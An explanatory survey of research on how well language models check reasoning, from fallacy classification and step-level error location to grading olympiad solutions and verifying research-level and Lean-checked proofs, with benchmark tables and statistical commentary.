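*A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models handle some kinds of bad inference better than others. Its dataset, FALLACIES, covers 232 types of fallacy. Of these, 24 are formal, meaning that the structure of the inference is invalid, and the rest are informal, such as appeals to irrelevant facts. GPT-4 drafted ten faulty steps for each type, and experts revised them. The experts then wrote a correct version of each step, changing as little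 as possible, which brought the total to 4,640 steps.

In one faulty step, the premises are "if you have a pinna (the outer ear), then you can hear" and "you do not have a pinna", and the conclusion is "you cannot hear". The corrected version changes the first premise to "if you do not have a pinna, then you cannot hear". This premise is false, but the conclusion now follows from the premises. GPT-4 accepted the corrected step.

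The models classified each step as correct or incorrect. GPT-3.5, Qwen-14B and Llama 2 70B each scored about 74% on steps for formal fallacies and 88% on steps for informal ones, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 scored 88.2% for formal fallacies and 87.2% for informal ones. So most models of that time were much worse at judging logical structure than content, while GPT-4 was about equally good at both. These accuracies combine sound and faulty steps, so they don't show whether the models more often accepted faulty steps or rejected sound ones.

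Naming the fallacy was far harder than judging whether a step was valid. Given all 232 names, GPT-4 picked the right one for 41.2% of formal fallacies, and most other models did so for less than 10%. Telling a model the name and definition of the relevant fallacy before it judged a step often made its judgment less accurate. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on formal fallacies fell from 73.3% to 54.0%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt interfered with the decision. Alternatively, mentioning a fallacy may have made the models more likely to judge any step invalid, even a sound one.

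### Longer chains and reasoning-trained models

Later tests moved from single steps to whole chains. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 15 models' solutions to logic and science problems, and people labeled the first error in each. The deductive part has 410 solutions to FOLIO problems, 210 of them flawed, with an average of 21 steps. In the table of results for this part, the two rates are for models with long reasoning switched off, and the last column gives balanced F1 with it switched on. The final row is a process reward model, which has no such setting.

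| Verifier | Acceptance rate | Localization rate | Balanced F1, reasoning off | Balanced F1, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 68.5% | 37.3% | 48.3 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.5% | 34.1% | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.5% | 17.1% | 28.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 79.5% | 12.8% | 22.0 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.5% | 23.2% | 36.7 | not applicable |

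All of these scores are well above the roughly 5% expected from random guessing, but far below the same models' results in mathematics. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 scored 80.1 on ProcessBench and 43.0 here. Reasoning clearly helped Qwen3-14B and probably helped GPT-5.5. The changes for Gemini and DeepSeek are small enough to be due to chance.

The length of the chains explains part of the gap with mathematics. Sound chains average 19.4 steps, so even a 3% false-alarm rate per step could cut their acceptance rate to about 55%, close to GPT-5.5's.

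Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. All three annotators agreed on 76.2% of the deductive chains that Sun and colleagues kept, and no solver checked the labels. If annotators accepted steps that leave a premise unstated while a verifier rejected them, the verifier would lose points on chains labeled sound and, in flawed chains, flag a step before the labeled error. GPT-5.5 flagged a step too early in 41.7% of flawed chains across all nine subjects, but the experiment can't show how many of these flags were reasonable.

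Wu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reasoning when they compared models' verdicts on individual steps with those of four graduate students. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the students on 77.3% of steps, and its reasoning version agreed on 87.2%. Both models had reference proofs. Agreement was 98.8% without reference proofs when the ordinary version only translated the steps into logic and a program called Prover9 checked them.

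### False statements and true statements that do not follow

In the deductive part of LSR-Ben, 85.7% of first errors in models' reasoning chains are conclusions that can't be derived from the available information, and 13.3% contradict information given in the problem. A verifier that only looks for false statements would therefore be of limited use.

Some datasets label factual errors and invalid inferences separately. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) has one label for whether a step's factual claims have support and another for whether its inference follows from earlier steps. When judging the inference, annotators assume the factual claims are supported. A step can therefore be factually correct but logically invalid, or the reverse.

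Sun and colleagues report how often verifiers miss each kind of error and how often they flag a step too early. Subtracting both rates from 100% gives the share of errors located correctly. Four strong general models, with reasoning off, located an average of 54% of steps that contradict the given information and 45% of steps that don't follow. For four process reward models, the averages were 27% and 26%. These figures cover all nine subjects, and the mix of subjects differs between the two kinds of error, so the nine-point gap for general models may not be due entirely to the kind of error.

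Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Correctness*. They took 200 sound proofs from a version of PrOntoQA and left 50 unchanged. In another 50, they inserted a false statement but kept the full proof. In a third set, they removed key steps and added irrelevant content, so the chains no longer contained a complete proof. The last set had both kinds of flaw. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had to label every step and say whether the steps supported the answer. The table shows how often the models' verdicts put a chain in the right group.

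| Chain | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 96% |
| False statement added, proof complete | 72% | 90% |
| Key steps removed | 84% | 92% |
| Both changes | 90% | 82% |

Neither model did worse on missing support than on a false statement when only one of the two was present. Of the 100 chains with key steps removed, GPT-4o wrongly judged 11 to be complete and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly judged 13. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning-trained model, did better on complete proofs, wrongly reporting a gap in 6 of 100, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. Removing steps from a short artificial proof and adding irrelevant ones probably leaves a more obvious gap than those in natural arguments.

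The researchers also asked the two models to label steps in natural chains as true, false or undetermined, given the premises. Both often confused "false" with "undetermined", and they rejected correct steps that needed several inferences. Their average scores were between 38 and 61 out of 100, but the scoring method exaggerates how poorly they did, because it gives each label's F1 score equal weight, however rare the label is. Suppose all 140 steps in a sample are true, and a model labels one of them undetermined and the rest true. It scores 99.6 for "true" and 0 for "undetermined", an average of 49.8. GPT-4o has this score on PrOntoQA steps written by DeepSeek-R1, and several of its other scores are just below 50.

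Syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, can directly test whether a believable conclusion makes a bad inference look valid. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) labels 160 syllogisms for validity and, separately, for whether the conclusion is believable. Across 14 models, accuracy was 10.8 points higher on average when the two labels matched (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable). The difference was below 2 points for the best models but reached 46.9 points for a weaker one. This suggests that the best models can largely ignore believability when judging validity, at least in two-premise arguments.

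Capable models still accept plausible but invalid steps in longer chains of reasoning. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that when OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, it tended to write that this was "a valid next step" without testing it. The steps it missed more often contained procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", while those it caught more often contained fractions, roots or other concrete mathematics that it could check.

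Models also supply premises that a written step leaves out. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a proof concludes that something is controlled because it is operational and has dispensers. The rule connecting these facts is in the problem, but the step doesn't cite it. Several models accepted the step, while Prover9, which was given only the cited premises, rejected it. Accepting the step was wrong only because the test required each step to cite everything it used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp made the opposite mistake, a plain error, when it rejected a valid step that combined two cases leading to the same conclusion.

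## Checking complete mathematical proofs

A proof ends with the statement the problem asked for, so a verifier can judge only the argument. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compares the style of correct proofs, and uses 382 competition problems with known final answers partly because these make correctness easier to judge. Its filter first compares the final answer with the known one, then has gpt-oss-120b check that each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The filter was right on 93.5% of 200 solutions, measured against GPT-5.4's verdicts after people had resolved the disagreements. This figure doesn't account for errors that both models overlooked.

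Omissions are also harder to judge in a proof, because some are normal. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe mathematicians' own proofs as often incomplete and full of tacit assumptions. A verifier has to distinguish a gap that any competent reader could fill from one where the hard part of the argument is missing.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, discuss an example from First Proof, a set of ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research. One question is whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that the two give probability zero to the same events. They are not equivalent, but a model answered that they are. Its proof starts from a premise it called "a fundamental result in constructive field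 theory", that the measure is equivalent to a simpler one. The premise is false in three dimensions, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the questions. A manual audit found that all eight proofs relied on an unsupported claim, but it confirmed no invented citations. An automatic check searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and had a model judge each match. It found unsupported claims in only four of the proofs. In the other four, no such phrase marked the unsupported claim, and the proof typically applied a real result where its conditions don't hold.

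A proof can also fail when its pieces are sound but don't fit together. For example, each small patch of a Möbius strip can be painted red on one side and blue on the other, but no choice of colors matches all the way around the strip. In another First Proof question, a model correctly showed that it could smooth a surface near each corner, but it never checked that the local changes agree where they overlap. A verifier that reads the steps one at a time may miss this kind of gap, because the missing argument concerns all the steps together.

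### AdvancedMathBench

Kong and colleagues released AdvancedMathBench in July 2026. One part tests models as provers on 245 problems, and the other, VerifierBench, tests them as verifiers on 888 proofs that models wrote. The problems come from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams, a student contest and textbooks.

In one item, the task is to prove that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. The proof shows that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle. Step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest curve. The experts marked this step as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive integer, because any integer n above 1 is smaller than n², so only 1 can be the largest. The experts also marked a mix-up about the sign of the curvature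 in step 5 as a recoverable error.

Kong and colleagues deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge. They had an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. Verifiers would probably do better on an ordinary mixture of proofs. The annotators could see models' assessments while they worked, and although they were told not to trust them, the assessments may have influenced some labels.

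A proof counts as valid only if the experts recorded no error of either kind, so a proof with a single recoverable error counts as flawed. Some of the flawed proofs that a lenient verifier passes may need only a small correction before a mathematician would pass them too.

### Verdicts and the reasons for them

VerifierBench scores the verifier's reasons and error locations as well as its verdict. gpt-oss-120b compares the reasons and locations with the experts' notes. A correct rejection gets full credit if the verifier found all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it found the first fatal error but missed smaller ones or added a few false complaints, and 0.5 if its reasons were poor. A wrong verdict gets 0. These grades agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

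The table shows averages over four runs at the highest reasoning effort. The verifiers did not see a reference solution.

| Verifier | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | Balanced F1, verdict | Score on flawed proofs, with reasons | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
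| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 70.9 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 68.9 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

The best balanced F1 is 76.0 for verdicts alone and 65.1 when reasons are graded too. The score on flawed proofs includes partial credit, so it does not equal the share of proofs that a verifier diagnosed correctly. GPT-5.5 earned about 0.75 per correct rejection (55.1 divided by 73.3). It could get this average by always finding the fatal error but missing the smaller ones, or by giving perfect reasons half of the time and poor ones the other half. Claude Opus 4.8 seldom rejected flawed proofs, but it earned about 0.92 per correct rejection, so at most around 15% of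 its correct rejections can have had poor reasons.

Claude's verdicts are more informative than their balanced F1 suggests, which is barely above the 50 that a coin toss would get. At the rates in the table, in a batch of 100 proofs, half of them valid, Claude would reject about 19 flawed proofs and 2 valid ones, so around nine in ten of its rejections would be right. But it would also pass 48 valid proofs and 31 flawed ones, so 39% of the proofs it approved would be flawed. GPT-5.5 would reject 37 flawed proofs and 11 valid ones, and pass 39 valid and 13 flawed, so a quarter of the proofs it approved would be flawed. Neither model's approval is enough to rely on a proof of this difficulty.

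More reasoning effort made little difference at this level. GPT-5.5 also scored 76.0 on verdicts at its second-highest setting, and 63.6 with reasons.

### What the verifiers got wrong

Kong and colleagues sorted the wrong verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2-Preview-35B by cause. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because of over-strictness. In one example, a verifier rejected a valid stability argument because it used a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Over-strictness is a broad category that covers rejecting proofs for omitted conventional steps, equivalent conventions and flaws of presentation. The count still suggests that GPT-5.5 rarely rejected a proof over an error it had made up.

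GPT-5.5 also passed 112 flawed proofs. In 51, it missed an unjustified logical leap, and in another 14, it missed that the proof left out a case or stopped before establishing its conclusion. So the same model objected to harmless gaps and accepted serious ones. Making the model stricter or more lenient can't fix both failures. It needs to get better at recognizing which omissions matter, a mathematical judgment that depends on the reader and the field.

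In 11 of the 112 proofs, the missed error was a trivial mistake in a reference, such as citing step 4 for an equality derived in steps 2 and 3. Intern-S2 was much more lenient, with 17 wrong rejections and 251 wrong acceptances, but the errors it missed had a similar mix of types.

### Training a verifier on expert labels

Kong and colleagues needed a verifier to grade the proofs in the other part of the benchmark, so they trained Intern-S2 with reinforcement learning. The table shows how its scores changed as they added each component. They tested it on 94 VerifierBench proofs kept out of the training data and scored only its verdicts.

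| Verifier | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2 before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert-labeled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight checks per proof | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
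| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |

Rewarding good reasons also improved the verdicts, by 2.6 points over rewarding the verdict alone. With only 94 proofs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The largest gain came from correcting an imbalance in the training data. The extra proofs that Kong and colleagues sent to experts were difficult, and most contained errors, so training on them made the verifier reject too many proofs. The researchers had the original models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 or similar models approved. The acceptance rate rose from 56.8% to 81.4%, while the rejection rate fell by less than three points. The last component is a rule that accepts a proof only if it passes all eight independent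 checks.

The final verifier beats GPT-5.5 by 11.5 points, but several things besides better mathematical judgment could contribute to this lead. It was trained on the same kind of expert labels that the test uses, so it could have learned how these experts distinguish routine omissions from errors. It also had eight attempts at each proof. Kong and colleagues' pipeline supplies a reference solution, which would be another advantage if the two general models did not receive one. The held-out proofs were not in the verifier's training data, but other proofs of the same problems may have been.

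### Grading olympiad solutions

A competition grader must decide whether a proof fails and, if it does, how many points it still earns. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested whether language models can do this in October 2026, using 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each one, they started from an official solution and a 7-point marking scheme, picked a target grade at random, and planted errors to bring the solution down to that grade. Errors in a fundamental step lost more points because they also undermine later steps. Two experts then graded the solutions.

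The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − D / E

Here D is the average squared difference between two sets of grades, and E is what this average would be if one set were shuffled at random. Identical grades give a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. If D is 2 and E is 8, for example, kappa is 0.75. Because the differences are squared, one seven-point disagreement counts as much as 49 one-point disagreements.

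The two experts' grades agreed with a kappa of 0.76. They matched exactly on 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. All the models stayed below a kappa of 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best without them reached 0.53. The root-mean-square difference between the experts' grades was 1.09 points. Ospanov and colleagues examined four models in more detail, and the majority vote over 16 attempts by each model missed the human grade by 2.1 to 3.1 points. Three of the four were too generous, by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average.

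When models were given the reference solution and marking scheme, agreement rose by 0.06 on average under majority voting. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with them because they could not follow the reference solution. The modest average gain is surprising because the flawed solutions are edited versions of the official ones, so a model could find many of the planted errors by comparing the two texts. This would not work for a student's proof that takes a different approach, so the benchmark may overstate how much a reference solution helps in ordinary grading. The benchmark also has only six problems, and several versions of one solution don't provide independent evidence.

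Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grading method, MABGrader, based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The options here are the eight possible grades. A model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. Acting as a judge, it then rates how fair a grade and its justification are, on a five-point scale that the method converts to a reward between 0 and 1. Each grade gets one turn. After that, the next turn goes to the grade with the highest value of

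average reward + c × √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of the current turn, N is how many turns the grade has had, and c sets how much to favor grades with few turns. Suppose the judge always rates grade 5 at 0.75, grade 3 at 0.5 and the other grades lower. With c = 0.25, the value in the main experiment, grade 5 gets the next three turns. By then its second term has shrunk enough for grade 3 to get another. In this way the method spends most of its 16 turns on grades that could plausibly be right.

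Replacing majority voting under an earlier grading prompt with MABGrader raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best of the four at 0.66, did not improve. The method may mostly correct weak or overly generous graders. It depends on a reference solution and marking scheme, so it can't yet help check a proof of a new theorem.

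The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 generate additional flawed solutions and fine-tuned two smaller models on them. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-27B's kappa from 0.36 to 0.47 when the model had the marking scheme, but the tuned model reached only 0.06 without it. The training data included the same olympiad problems as the test, so the gain may not carry over to new problems.

Other results look better partly because they use another measure. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a paper on training models to solve problems, validated its graders on 90 proofs. It reports a correlation with human grades of 0.766 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and above 0.8 for an average over three different models. Correlation ignores constant leniency, so a grader that gave every proof two points too many would still score 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher than its successor did, so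 a comparison between two provers is unfair if different models grade them.

### Research-level proofs

Research-level proofs usually have no marking scheme, and few people can check the labels. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used 21 model-written proofs of First Proof questions. Experts had already judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 flawed.

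Sun's agent checks a proof by trying to write out each step in more detail, rather than by looking for errors directly. If it can't expand a step, it treats that as a sign of a gap. For each step, it lists the parts of the proof and the outside results that the step relies on, and the background that the step treats as trivial. A step passes only if the agent can give a proof or a precise source for each outside result and show that the result applies there. To call a step flawed, the agent must find a specific fault, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and confirm it in a second check. All other steps stay open. The agent accepts the proof once every step has passed, and rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

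These rules target the kind of unsupported premise that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found. The table gives averages over three trials. A flawed proof counts as caught only if the verifier also identified a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs caught, of 10 | Total, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
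| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent caught every flawed proof, but it judged the same number of proofs correctly as the much simpler method of reading one sentence at a time. It caught one more flawed proof than that method and accepted one fewer valid one. The results are weak evidence that the detailed record of dependencies helps, though they are consistent with a benefit from reading in small pieces.

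The three valid proofs that the agent failed to accept all relied on unstated conventions. Two divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated condition allows these entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive for the usual kernels. The third relies on a property that researchers in its field take for granted in a certain class of groups. A referee might ask for a sentence of explanation in such cases but would not reject the proof. GPT-5.5 made similar mistakes on university-level proofs.

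Another result makes the whole test hard to interpret. With a single prompt asking for any flaws or nontrivial gaps, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from online discussions of First Proof, and the other models may have too. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, but a model can benefit from training data without mentioning it. If leakage doesn't explain Gemini's result, a short prompt to a different model worked better than the agent.

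In *TCSALGBENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier in a more realistic setting, on new proofs that no expert had graded. Their benchmark asks models to prove 398 theorems from 138 recent papers in theoretical computer science. The verification pipeline first checks that any result a proof cites matches its source. GPT-5.5 is then given only the theorem and the proof and judges the proof three times. The pipeline accepts the proof if at least two verdicts are positive. One of the researchers reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct.

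This is encouraging but establishes little. Even if the ten proofs were a random sample, all ten would be correct about half of the time if 7% of accepted proofs were flawed, and about 5% of the time if 26% were flawed. Ruling out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take about 60 accepted proofs with no errors. All ten also came from one prover, GPT-5.5 itself, working on theorems whose statements the researchers had reviewed by hand. Because the review covered only accepted proofs, it doesn't show how many correct proofs the pipeline rejected.

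Yang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same submissions. It accepted proofs of slightly more theorems than GPT-5.5 did for two of the four proving methods (103 against 101, and 96 against 93), and 12 fewer for each of the other two (72 against 84, and 84 against 96). On VerifierBench, Claude had been far more lenient than GPT-5.5. A model's strictness evidently also depends on the prompt and the proofs, so its rates from one benchmark may not hold in another pipeline.

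In support of their verifier, Yang and colleagues cite other benchmarks, where model judges agreed with people on 95% of 250 responses to false statements and on more than 90% of 100 computer science proofs. The judge for the proofs had a reference proof, and the researchers acknowledge that these figures don't directly validate their own verifier.

### Newer models and famous problems

The tests described here don't include the strongest models released since September 2026 as verifiers. Those models are better provers than earlier ones. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without an error. An AI check classified the proofs, then two experts reviewed every proof in the error class and a sample from another class, and corrected the check's mistakes. This is weak evidence of how well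 the new models would find errors in someone else's proof, and the propositions are ancient and well known.

Recent AI proofs of famous problems have not relied on language models as the final check of correctness. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts unpacked that proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was too long for human readers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made it with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that prose versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

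The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran many of these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude ran the programs, which determined whether the proof was valid.

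Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared online on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Human referees could hardly have read it that fast. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Masullo himself considered the manuscript far from ready and said it had problems. Finding some faults in such a draft is much easier than confirming that a finished proof has none.

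## Whether the ability to solve carries over to checking

Newer models write better proofs than older ones. This makes them better verifiers only to the extent that the ability to solve a problem carries over to checking someone else's solution. Researchers have reported conflicting results on whether models are better at solving or at checking.

### Why checking might be easier, and why it might not

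Checking a solution can take less work than finding it, because the verifier doesn't have to search. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, a person may have to try dozens of candidates, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this the computational form of the "generation-verification gap". A verifier given a reasoning chain also doesn't have to devise an approach, and can reject the chain after finding one bad step.

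Davidson and colleagues studied another form of the gap, in factual knowledge. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and later training on unrelated material weakened their ability to confirm facts less than their ability to state them. But after retraining on a changed version of a fact, the models stated the new answer while confirming both the old and the new one. Recognition may therefore rest partly on familiarity, which is a poor guide when a false step resembles many true ones.

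A chain written in words is also harder to check than a multiplication. The verifier has to examine every step before accepting the chain, and to identify the first error it must judge all the earlier steps sound. If a step gives a result without an argument, the verifier may have to search for the argument itself, much as a solver would. Fluent text can lead the verifier to make the same mistake as the writer, whereas a solver starts from the problem alone. Training mostly rewards solving. In reinforcement learning on math problems, a model typically earns its reward for a correct final answer and gets no practice at finding errors in other people's work.

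### Evidence from 2023 and 2024

Early tests mostly showed that models were poor at checking. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, asked models whether answers to math, coding and general questions were correct. They picked convincing wrong answers, such as the one a model gave most often. Medium-sized and smaller models did about as well as random guessing. PaLM-2-L, a large Google model, did clearly better on math and general questions but reached only 54% on code.

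Luo and colleagues also found that models were worse at judging answers to problems they were unsure how to solve. They measured a model's certainty by sampling many of its answers to a problem and comparing the counts of the two most common. A split of 60 to 2 indicates high certainty, and a split of 31 to 30 indicates almost none.

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) compared solving and checking across 17 models and 15 datasets. Checking scores rose roughly in line with solving scores. They were higher than solving scores in math and code, but lower in tasks that depend on small details, such as counting the objects in a list. Every model also misjudged other answers to some questions it had answered correctly.

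The two scores are hard to compare, however. Lin and colleagues measured solving by accuracy and checking by the standard F1 score for wrong answers. Since 51.6% of the answers were wrong, a coin toss gets an F1 of 50.8, and a verifier that flags every answer gets 68.1. With worked examples in the prompt, only GPT-4 beat 68.1, scoring 86.0. Auto-J, a small model trained to write critiques, scored 65.3 against 59.9 for GPT-3.5, but it could have done so by judging better or just by flagging more answers. The link between solving and checking among the weaker models is therefore less informative than it looks.

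Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, found that models differed more in grading than in solving. Models such as DeepSeek-V2 and Claude 3 Sonnet came close to GPT-4 at solving the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but fell more than 20 points behind it at grading solutions to them. The skills may be separate, or GSM8K may have become too easy to distinguish the models, since GPT-4 already solved over 90% of it. Results on the grading test varied widely in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), where Qwen2.5-32B scored 55.6 on the test's combined measure and Mistral-7B scored 4.0.

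The best-known claim that models solve better than they check comes from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains that PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking swapped objects. People without special training labeled four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly on the first error. GPT-4, the best model tested, judged 52.9% of the chains correctly.

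GPT-3.5-Turbo often seems to have found no mistakes. When it read whole chains, it scored 11.33% on word sorting and 2.00% on logical deduction, exactly what a verifier would score by always answering "no mistake".

When Tyen and colleagues told a model which step was wrong, it could often repair the solution. Accuracy rose on the five tasks, with little effect on answers that were already correct. They concluded that models fail to correct themselves because they can't find their errors, rather than because they can't fix them. But the location is a large hint, because the model can infer from it that the chain is flawed and that everything before the marked step is sound. The model then only has to solve the rest.

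The claim that language models can't find such errors no longer holds for newer models. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with reasoning-trained models. The table shows the percentage of chains for which each model correctly located the error or correctly reported that there was none.

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | o3 |
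|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

OpenAI's o3 averages 83.7% across the tasks, against 39.8% for GPT-4. This comparison slightly exaggerates the progress, because GPT-4 was shown the whole chain at once and had reached 52.9% when it judged one step at a time. The two Qwen3 models differ mainly in reasoning training, which helped a lot on three tasks and hardly at all on the other two. The Instruct model's 2.8% on word sorting is lower than it would have scored by never reporting an error, so it may have misread the task or flagged sound steps.

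### Locating errors with a solution to compare

If models fail to find errors because they can't solve the problem, a reference solution should help. Srivatsa and colleagues tested this with 1,002 incorrect student solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 flawed solutions to harder problems from PRM800K. The models only had to name the step where the first error appeared.

The models saw the problem and the flawed solution under three conditions: alone, with the dataset's reference solution, or with a corrected version. The same model wrote the corrected version, using the reference solution to change only what was wrong. The table shows the results for PRM800K, where random guessing finds 9.5% of errors. The first column is the share of the underlying problems that each model could solve.

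| Model | Solves the problem | No solution to compare | Reference solution | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 85.4% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 69.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 48.2% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 87.3% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

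The first five models could solve between 77% and 92% of the grade-school problems. When they checked solutions to those problems, they averaged 50.2% with no other solution to compare against, 59.5% with the reference solution and 63.7% with the corrected version.

A worked example in the researchers' prompt shows why the corrected version can help. Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the student must find the total. The student's step 1 says she sold 48 in April, step 2 computes 48 × 2 = 96 for May, and step 3 adds them to get 144. The reference solution has two steps, 48 / 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72, so its first step corresponds to the student's second. A corrected version of the student's solution would keep step 1, change step 2 to 48 / 2 = 24, and give 72 in step 3, so the first step that differs from the original would be the student's first error.

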